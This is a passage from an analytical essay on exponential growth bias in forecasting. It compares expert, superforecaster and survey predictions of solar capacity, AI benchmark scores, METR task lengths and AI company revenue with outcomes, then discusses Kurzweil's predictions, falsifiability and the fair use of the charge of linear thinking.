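By 2024, the straight-line forecast of solar capacity was about 14 times too low and the exponential forecast was five times too high. The exponential forecast, which assumed growth of 50 per cent a year, would reach about 115,000 GW by 2030, roughly ten times the capacity of all the world's power stations today. The best forecast would have used compound growth at a falling rate.

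It is less clear that linear thinking caused the error. The 244 GW comes from a scenario that assumed governments would adopt no new energy policies, and solar power then depended on subsidies. New installations in Spain almost stopped in 2009 after the country capped its subsidies. Analysts who remembered this had reason to doubt that growth would last, even if they understood compounding. That reason is weaker for the later outlooks, because by then the analysts had seen installations exceed their projections several times.

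In 2011, Naam asked in *Scientific American* whether solar cells followed something like Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He expected prices to keep falling by a steady percentage, which is an exponential decline. In 2020 he wrote that they had fallen even faster, so his forecast was also too cautious.

Forecasters have overestimated progress in other green technologies. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of their median forecasts for 2024 with the outcomes. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01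 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

### What the tournament expected of AI

The same people expected too little of AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
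| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A low probability for something that later happens is not always a mistake. If a forecaster gives many outcomes a 25 per cent chance, about a quarter of them should happen, and the experts' 43.5 per cent for QuALITY is hardly an error. The superforecasters' probabilities are harder to defend, since they average less than 10 per cent and are all wrong in the same direction. But the four errors are not independent, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who misjudged that would have been wrong about all of them.

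The superforecasters did no worse than the experts across the 38 questions with known answers. Individuals in both groups failed to beat either of two simple programs, one that continued the current trend and one that predicted no change. The institute points out that these programs did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The participants didn't take a compounding test, so the results can't show whether those who were worst at compounding also forecast the least AI progress.

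Earlier forecasts of AI have a mixed record. In one survey, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, after the arrival of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions "just right" overall. But the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Both can be correct, because forecasts can be about right on average across many milestones and still miss a sudden improvement in one kind of system.

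### Fifteen programming problems

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts, made in November and December 2025, of the best AI score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected it to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Just after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

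A reader's comment on the results makes the miss look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, two of which no model had solved before. The expert forecast for 2030 came true early because one model solved four more problems than each of the earlier leaders.

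The forecasts were still very cautious. A rise from about 7 per cent in 2025 to 14 per cent in 2026 is a doubling, which is fairly ambitious. But linear growth of seven points a year from there would give about 42 per cent by the end of 2030, and the experts' median forecast was 33. They must therefore have expected progress to slow or the remaining problems to be much harder, although the medians for the two years may come from different people, so no single expert need have expected this path.

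### People who expected fast progress

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through its social media posts and newsletter. They were unusually confident in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports how accurate their forecasts were.

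| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, immediately raising the best scores to about 72 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and 24 per cent on FrontierMath. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, two others were too low and one was too high. The respondents were evidently not all as cautious as the superforecasters. But those who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 forecast the scores no better than those who expected it later.

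Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen of the forecasters gave. On Cybench, some had not extended the existing trend and just said that the test was hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. Better arithmetic would not correct that judgement about what companies will disclose. On SWE-Bench Verified, some people forecast scores that were too high because they argued that scores usually rise quickly through the steep middle of an S-curve.

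Revenue is a better test of exponential growth bias because it has no maximum. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and Epoch AI later estimated $6.4 billion for December. These two figures allow a rough comparison.

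| Method | Yearly revenue at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Add the same amount every four months | $11.5 billion |
| Multiply by the same factor every four months | $16.2 billion |
| Median forecast | $16 billion |
| Actual | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast matches exponential growth. Many forecasters wrote that they assumed revenue would double or triple every year, but it grew 4.8-fold. They compounded correctly but used a growth rate that was far too low, so reminding them to think exponentially would not have helped.

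The group also overestimated some kinds of growth. They expected the share of Americans who named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4 per cent to 2 per cent, but it reached about 0.6 per cent. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8.

### Benjamin Todd's two mistakes

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with the results. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had done somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He thinks a forecaster would have done well by taking what these executives expected within six months and allowing six to 18 months for it.

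Todd was too cautious himself, although he had expected more than most people. In August 2025 he forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score was already 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

He gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or the old one would return, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. This was reasonable, since damping a recent trend improves forecasts on average, but the faster trend continued.

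METR's measurements of task length show how much depended on that judgement. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for task length at around 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. GPT-5, the leading model that month, could complete tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes with a 50% success rate. The table extends this to the end of 2026.

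| Method | Task length at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line at the 2025 pace | about 7 hours |
| Doubling every 210 days | about 12 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days | about 31 hours |

METR's estimate for the best model had reached about 12 hours by February 2026. The straight-line forecast was the least accurate, but a forecast that compounded perfectly at the historical rate would still have been ten months late.

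Some people doubted that the trend would last. One post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, criticised people for using "straight-lines-on-graphs" arguments to justify predictions of very capable AI before 2030. Those lines were straight on a logarithmic scale, so this was a criticism of exponential extrapolation. In 2026 the post's author added, "It looks like I was wrong!"

Todd's other mistake is much closer to exponential growth bias. He had not fully appreciated that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is the same size as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, not from 10 to 12. This doubling rule works well for low scores but must fail for high ones, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. On an S-curve, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones (the odds) grows by the same factor over equal periods. The table shows how higher scores would change in the time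 it takes a score to rise from 2 to 4 per cent.

| Current score | Add two points | Double the score | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 52% | 100% | 67% |
| 90% | 92% | 180% | 95% |

Neglect of compounding is easy to recognise when scores are low, because the straight-line forecast soon falls far below the other two. When scores are around 50 per cent, a forecaster also has to judge how soon the curve will flatten, so a forecast that is too low may instead come from expecting the last problems to be very hard.

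FrontierMath scores were in that middle range when they began to rise sharply. The best score rose from 24 per cent at the end of 2024 to about 41 per cent a year later. None of the standard ways of extending that trend to September 2026 comes close to the actual score of 94 per cent. A straight line gives 53 per cent, an S-curve 55 per cent and an exponential 60 per cent. Todd admits that he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up again. He writes that he had corrected both of his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

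Todd did better on task length. Most forecasters expected the best model to complete three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, a level that AI reached in April. He had predicted six hours, which seemed on track in October. His forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by then, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The superforecasters' figure was about three times the companies' yearly revenue at the end of 2025, whereas extending the previous year's growth in a straight line would have given only about $54 billion.

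### Thirty years for an unsolved problem

The largest error concerns mathematics. In December 2024, researchers surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These seven famous problems each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, although Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

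The researchers expected a wait of about 30 years, but it seems to have lasted less than two. Kurzweil would say they assumed progress would continue at its 2024 pace. By the formula used earlier to check his 20,000 years, fitting 30 years of progress at that pace into 21 months would require the pace to double about every three and a half months. METR's task lengths have recently been doubling at close to that rate, so linear thinking could produce an error this large.

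Todd's account of his forecast suggests another explanation. He had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly because he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. He also thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Someone who believes in that gap can accept that test scores are growing exponentially and still expect a long wait. In terms of the accelerating-returns argument, he doubted that the graphed quantity tracked the ability that mattered. His doubt was sensible, but the gap turned out to be small in mathematics.

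In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict these results. Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus had explained exponential growth clearly with the example of the trillion-pound baby, so his mistake probably didn't come from misunderstanding it.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some people who took exponential growth very seriously expected too much progress, at least at first. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027*, month by month, how AI might take over AI research and become superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

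In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the AI 2027 scenario, which they had helped write. They concluded that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. They had expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

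Progress on task length was almost exactly on pace with a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at only two-thirds of the pace of the curve the forecasters originally published, which contained an error. A critic could fairly judge them by the published curve, since that is the one readers saw.

The gap later narrowed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in August that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario. By then, the largest AI company's revenue was well ahead of the scenario, in which that company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year.

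By then, the same forecasters had also made the opposite mistake. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had improved faster than they expected. They had thought that task length was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to four months, and Lifland shortened his to four and a half. Over a year, a doubling time of 5.5 months gives about 4.5-fold growth, while four months gives eightfold growth. The forecasters had built models of compounding growth but underestimated its rate.

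In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. The estimate relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also covers only one company and one quantity, so it doesn't mean that the whole scenario is ahead of schedule.

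ryan_greenblatt's record has a similar pattern. He had thought it plausible that AI would complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025. GPT-5 managed less than a third of that, and he concluded that progress was faster than in the past but not much faster. The best model passed eight hours about six months later.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that many of these apparent successes come from using the wrong measure. He converted models' scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR task lengths so that he could compare them with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. All his figures are for tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time.

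| Source of the estimate | Times OpenAI's internal figure | Times Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trend, for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmark trend, for the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to a 26.7-hour task, so the internal figures must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is surprisingly short for systems that solve famous mathematical problems.

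A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If each doubling takes four months, real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks but could still be growing just as fast. Naam also says that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal task length grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend lines predict. If that slower growth continues, it will matter more than the size of the gap. But four months is a short period, and the internal figures depend on which jobs staff choose to give the AI.

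Requiring 80 per cent success makes the numbers look especially low. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They can therefore probably complete tasks of around two hours half the time, which is about ten times the 12-minute length they can complete 80 per cent of the time. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but only a quarter of complex coding tasks for running models.

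Naam's article lists three objections to his comparison. One is that some of the tasks staff give to AI may be impossible. If 15 per cent of them are, the AI has to complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, it can never reach 80 per cent. METR, by contrast, built its original test from tasks that people had completed. This objection could explain a good part of the gap. Checking it would require people to attempt a sample of the tasks the AI failed.

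The benchmark index may also be a poor way to estimate task length. It would have to overstate the length by a factor of more than 30 to explain the entire gap, but a smaller error, together with impossible tasks, could still explain much of the gap.

METR's own work gives Naam some support. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) says that all the tasks in one of its main sets are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI kept improving exponentially on some work but was weaker at tasks that need judgement. When models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

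The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could reduce the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model available from any company. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with the same companies' internal results. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls Anthropic's redactions in METR's report irresponsible.

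## When the charge of linear thinking makes a forecast impossible to refute

Naam and the forecasters he criticises could settle part of their disagreement by having people attempt the tasks that AI failed, and the results could prove either side wrong. Some arguments about exponential growth cannot be refuted, because their supporters can fit any result to the forecast and treat critics' doubts as further evidence for it.

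### What it takes to be wrong

The philosopher Karl Popper called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he contrasted Einstein's theory of gravity with the psychology of Alfred Adler. Einstein had predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and the astronomers who measured it during the 1919 eclipse could have found him wrong. Popper thought Adler's theory could explain anything. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another gives his life to save it, Adler's followers could explain both acts by feelings of inferiority, saying that each man needed to prove he dared to do what he did.

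"Machines will surpass human intelligence" is unfalsifiable because machines could always do so next year. Adding "by 2045" makes it falsifiable. An unfalsifiable claim may still be true, but its supporters can't count the lack of a refutation in its favor.

People can also protect a testable claim from tests. Popper complained that the Marxists he knew attributed disagreement to class interest, and the followers of Freud to repression. Each group then treated its critics' objections as further evidence for its theory.

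In the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to the habit of explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that he is wrong. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, whose father argues that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and whose mother replies that he only says so because he is a man. Psychologists who study compound interest can show that an answer is wrong before they explain the mistake, because they know the correct answer. When someone in 2026 dismisses criticism of a forecast for 2035 as linear thinking, the correct answer isn't known yet.

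The title of the web page *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* breaks Lewis's rule. The page reprints some of Kurzweil's replies to critics in *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil sorts most of these objections by what they claim, for example that growth will flatten or that software will be a bottleneck.

### Claims that can explain any result

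Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains three claims that together could excuse almost any failed forecast. He writes that an exponential trend in its early stages "looks like no trend at all", so flat data need not count against him. When growth stops, he says that one technical approach has run out and another will take over. And when well-informed people doubt the forecast, he says they hold the "intuitive linear" view.

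All three are sometimes true. But a forecast becomes impossible to refute when the forecaster can defend it with whichever one is needed, without saying beforehand when that one would not apply.

The public may not notice the early stages of exponential growth, but they can still be measured. Kurzweil's example is the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it went from 20 million to 80 million in the same time, and everybody noticed. But the network quadrupled in both periods, and anyone who plotted the early counts on a logarithmic scale would have seen a steep line. A forecaster who says growth is still too small to see should therefore be able to point to a quantity that is already multiplying.

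The claim about new approaches needs a time limit, because otherwise a stall of any length can be explained as a wait for the next approach. The slowest doublings in Kurzweil's history of computing took three years, so he could reasonably agree that the claim had failed if computing speed per dollar did not double even once in ten years.

By the time of *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil had restricted his law to information technologies. When people point out that razors have gone from one blade to two to four and ask where the eight-blade razor is, he replies that shavers are "not (yet) an information technology". He also says that medicine used to progress linearly and has only recently become an information technology. The restriction is sensible, but the "yet" is risky, because if a field counts as an information technology only once its growth becomes exponential, no field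 can ever be a counterexample. Kurzweil avoids this problem where he names fields in advance, as he does with computing, the internet and the understanding of the genome and the brain.

### Arnold Kling's question

On the economics website Econlib (2005), the economist Arnold Kling asked readers how anyone would know that the economy was on Kurzweil's path until it was almost at the end. A possible answer comes from an essay by Kling that a reader quoted there. In it, he reasoned that if innovation doubles every decade, the growth rate of productivity should double too. Productivity growth of 3.5 per cent a year in the decade to 2005 would become 7 per cent in the decade to 2015 and 14 per cent in the decade to 2025. The table shows the resulting productivity levels, with 2005 as 1.

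| Yearly growth | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kling's version of Kurzweil (7%, then 14%) | 1.97 | 7.3 |
| Steady 3.5% | 1.41 | 1.99 |
| Steady 1.6%, the average from 1960 to 1992 | 1.17 | 1.37 |

By 2015 the first path would have been easy to tell from the others, so a test was possible long before the end of the forecast period. American productivity grew by roughly 2 per cent a year or less in both decades, and Kling's version failed badly.

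But Kling had put the forecast into numbers himself, and Kurzweil had not agreed to them. One commenter pointed out at the time that faster innovation need not raise productivity growth if each piece of research achieves less than the last. Another said that his computer had become many times more powerful in five years, but he had not. A defender of Kurzweil can therefore blame the failure on Kling's translation, as can happen whenever a forecaster leaves it to other people to turn a forecast into numbers.

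Kling's essay also applies the word "linear" to exponential growth. His example of the "intuitive linear" view is someone who expects productivity to keep growing at 1.6 per cent a year. A commenter asked whether that forecast was linear or exponential. It is exponential, since a constant percentage compounds. When a forecaster expects the growth rate itself to keep doubling, even a critic who compounds correctly can be called a linear thinker.

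### How Kurzweil's dated predictions scored

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the 1990s, Kurzweil took a risk that most futurists avoid and described the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in detail. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and found 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Others often repeat the resulting figure of 86 per cent, and *futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis calling it "stunning". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment of 108 predictions from the same book, and calls scoring them "a difficult and contentious exercise".

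For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI forecasting at the University of Oxford, sought independent grades. Nine volunteers rated predictions from a list of 172 on a five-point scale from true to false, as did a second group recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia.

| Graders | Predictions on the list | True or nearly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier assessment | 108 | 94% |
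| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% |

The volunteers' figures are shares of all their judgements. They called 46 and 57 per cent false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at grading himself. Volunteers later judged about half of his predictions for 2019 plainly false.

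Part of the gap comes from how generously one reads the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, citing iPods pinned to blouses and a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he marked this essentially correct, partly because one chip can contain several processors. One of Armstrong's readers objected that a chip with several processors is still one computer. The volunteers may have been too strict, since someone who doesn't know a product exists will mark a prediction of it false.

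The lists also divide the text differently, which can change the score. One volunteer marked "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" as false, and the next statement, that local roads are still mostly conventional, as true. Counting these separately gives Kurzweil one right out of two, although the correct one was hardly a prediction. Many of the other predictions depend on one another. Another reader noted that a forecaster could make a thousand predictions about computer speed in successive minutes, and nearly all would come true or fail together.

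Kurzweil's treatment of near misses matters most for exponential forecasts. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would run at 20 petaflops (20 million billion operations a second) by 2009. A critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that it was off by a few years, because IBM was building such a machine for 2012. By his own account, the IBM machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer of 2010. Both men were describing the same error, because a quantity that doubles every year and is three years behind schedule is an eighth of what was predicted. Exponential forecasts will therefore look much more accurate when forecasters grade them by date than by quantity.

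Kurzweil uses a bet to defend the same leniency. In 2002, he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 over whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine has to be mistaken for a human in conversation. Kurzweil imagines a machine that fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil says his own vision would be "essentially correct", because critics like Kapor think he is wrong by centuries. This is a fair way to compare two people's views of the future, but it works for grading a forecast only if the forecaster says beforehand how late is too late, as the bet does with its 2029 deadline.

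Predictions about jewellery and keyboards are a weak test of the accelerating-returns argument. Kurzweil says his most important predictions are implicit in his graphs, and these can be proved wrong because they contain numbers, such as the yearly doubling of computing speed per dollar. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that for graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2021, each doubling took about two and a half years. Over 15 years that is a 64-fold gain, whereas yearly doubling would give nearly 33,000-fold. The study covers only one kind of chip, but it suggests that growth stayed exponential at a much lower rate than Kurzweil described.

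### Paul Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that the singularity was not near. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, quotes both their article and Kurzweil's reply at length. Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's law was not a law of physics but an assumption that past rates of progress would continue, so it would work until it didn't. They added that faster hardware would not be enough, because writing the software would first require a scientific understanding of human thought.

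They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more.

Allen and Greaves claimed that each advance makes the next one harder. This is not linear thinking, and even in Kurzweil's model of computing, such growing difficulty can be enough to end exponential growth.

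Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, began by saying that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book, then addressed Allen's objections. The opening remark is about the critic, but it is relevant if the book had already answered him.

To the complaint that his law was not a physical one, he answered that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from unpredictable parts. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he thinks technology projects add up in the same way. The comparison depends on how independent the projects are. If each of *N* projects varies with variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

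σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

If the projects are uncorrelated, the variation in their average shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, roughly as it does for molecules in a gas. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million projects still varies about a third as much as a single project, measured by standard deviation. Technology projects share investors, suppliers and physical limits, so they are unlikely to be as independent as molecules. Kurzweil has better evidence in the historical record, where he finds that computing kept improving through two world wars and the Great Depression.

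Kurzweil answered Allen's objection that exponential trends "work until they don't" by saying that Allen was confusing one approach with the longer trend. Engineers eventually could not make vacuum tubes any smaller, and the pressure to find a replacement led to transistors. A century of computing supports this answer. But pressure to find a replacement doesn't guarantee that one exists, and Kurzweil gave no limit on how long the search might take.

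Kurzweil's strongest argument was that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every neural circuit. He understood Allen to say that every circuit is unique, which would require a design of hundreds of trillions of bytes. By his estimate, the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of relevant information, so the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. This is strong evidence against the claim that every circuit has its own design, but weaker evidence against the complexity brake, because a short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from its results. Biologists have had nearly the whole human genome since 2003 and still cannot work out from it how people think.

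Kurzweil answered the objection with arguments about computing and biology, so he did not need the charge of linear thinking. The blogger who compared the two articles still thought Allen's view was more realistic. He suspected Kurzweil of reasoning that future problems would be solved because past ones had been.

Events since then have favoured Kurzweil, though not quite by the route either man stressed. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways Allen thought the software might arrive: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. The systems that now solve open problems in mathematics came from training large networks on text, which is closest to the third. The complexity brake may well exist in neuroscience but have had little effect on AI. If so, Allen was wrong about what the technology required, and a better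 understanding of compound growth would not have corrected that mistake.

### What a proven bias can establish

Suppose psychologists had proved that almost everyone underestimates exponential growth. What would that say about a particular forecast? It depends on how often people would doubt the forecast if it were true and how often they would doubt it if it were false. If someone gives a forecast a 30 per cent chance and then learns that another person doubts it, Bayes's rule gives the new probability as

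0.3 × *a* / (0.3 × *a* + 0.7 × *b*)

where *a* is the chance of doubt if the forecast is true and *b* the chance of doubt if it is false.

| Doubt if true | Doubt if false | Probability after hearing the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 80% | 95% | 27% |
| 40% | 90% | 16% |
| 95% | 80% | 34% |

In the first row, people doubt true and false forecasts equally often, so their doubt is not evidence against the forecast. The probability stays the same rather than rising, so their bias is not evidence for the forecast either. The second row is probably more realistic for the general public, whose doubt is weak evidence against a forecast. The third might describe a specialist who can often tell good forecasts from bad ones.

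Doubt supports a forecast, as in the last row, only if people doubt true forecasts more often than false ones. Laboratory studies of compounding show that people give low answers when growth is exponential, which suggests that they would doubt many true forecasts of exponential growth. But these studies can't show that people would doubt false forecasts less often.

A proven bias is a stronger reply to many doubters than to one. If ten people judged the forecast independently, each with the rates in the second row, and all doubted it, the probability would fall from 30 per cent to about 7. If all ten doubted it because of one shared bias, the other nine doubts would add almost nothing to the first, and the probability would stay near 27 per cent. A forecaster may therefore fairly say that most people would find the forecast absurd whether or not it was true. This answers the fact that people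 doubt the forecast, but not any reasons they give. If one of the ten points to a shortage of electricity, or to a test that measures the wrong thing, that reason is as good or bad as it would be coming from anyone else.

### Tests of fair use

The charge of linear thinking is fair, and leaves the forecast open to refutation, when it meets three conditions:

- The forecast names a quantity, a growth rate and a date.
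- The forecaster has said what result would count as failure.
- There is evidence that this critic extrapolated linearly.

The first two are easiest to meet in writing. *Exponentially counterintuitive*, a newsletter article, recommends writing down what we expect from exponential growth and later comparing it with what happened, partly because people forget that they failed to imagine the outcome. The author wonders how much better the debate about COVID-19 would have been if politicians and commentators had done this.

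Evidence that a critic is thinking linearly can come from their working or from a forecast of theirs that rises by equal amounts. Todd, for example, had a written forecast and could say where he had added instead of multiplied. If there is neither to examine, one can ask the critic where the trend would lead in five years if it continued. A critic who answers correctly and still doubts the forecast is questioning whether the trend will persist or whether it measures the right thing.

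Schrittwieser's predictions of September 2025 partly meet these conditions. His forecast that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 has a date, and the METR trend he cited supplies a quantity and a rate. To reach eight hours by the end of June 2026, task length had to double about every six months from GPT-5's level in August 2025. At the historical doubling time of seven months, it would have fallen just short, at under seven hours. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) gives a doubling time of three to four months since 2024. At three and a half months, task length would have reached about 19 hours.

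He did not specify a success rate in the prediction, so a supporter and a critic could each claim to have been right. The prediction came true months early at a 50 per cent success rate, but it had probably not come true by the end of June at 80 per cent, where models had reached only three hours in April.

Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, but he did not say what score on the OpenAI test he cited would count as a match. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the professionals in about 71 per cent of comparisons, which would meet most thresholds. His prediction for the end of 2027, that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks, is worded so loosely that it could hardly turn out false.

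His predictions therefore do better than his diagnosis. He shows no straight-line forecast by any of the people he criticises.

The Foundation for American Innovation's essay on "exponential blindness" has the same weakness. Its main example is the paper that fitted an S-curve to METR's data, and it points out that OpenAI and Anthropic released models that contradicted the paper's forecast the day the paper appeared. The forecast did fail, but the researchers had considered an exponential and rejected it, so they were not blind to it.

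The sceptics' slogan that every exponential becomes an S-curve is worse than either, because it names no quantity, ceiling or date. If growth continues for another ten years, a sceptic can say that we are still on the early part of the curve, just as Kurzweil can say that flat data are the early part of an exponential. Sceptics can avoid this by giving numbers, as the S-curve paper did. In 2005, one of Kling's commenters made the untestable claim that trees do not grow to the sky. He also expected the American economy to keep growing at about its past rate, a testable forecast that proved correct.

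Sceptics use Bulverism too. Another of Kling's commenters suggested that people believed Kurzweil because they wanted his predictions to come true. Perhaps some did. By the same reasoning, if people would hope for immortality and abundance whether or not either was coming, their hope is not evidence for or against the forecast.

### Scepticism that can lose

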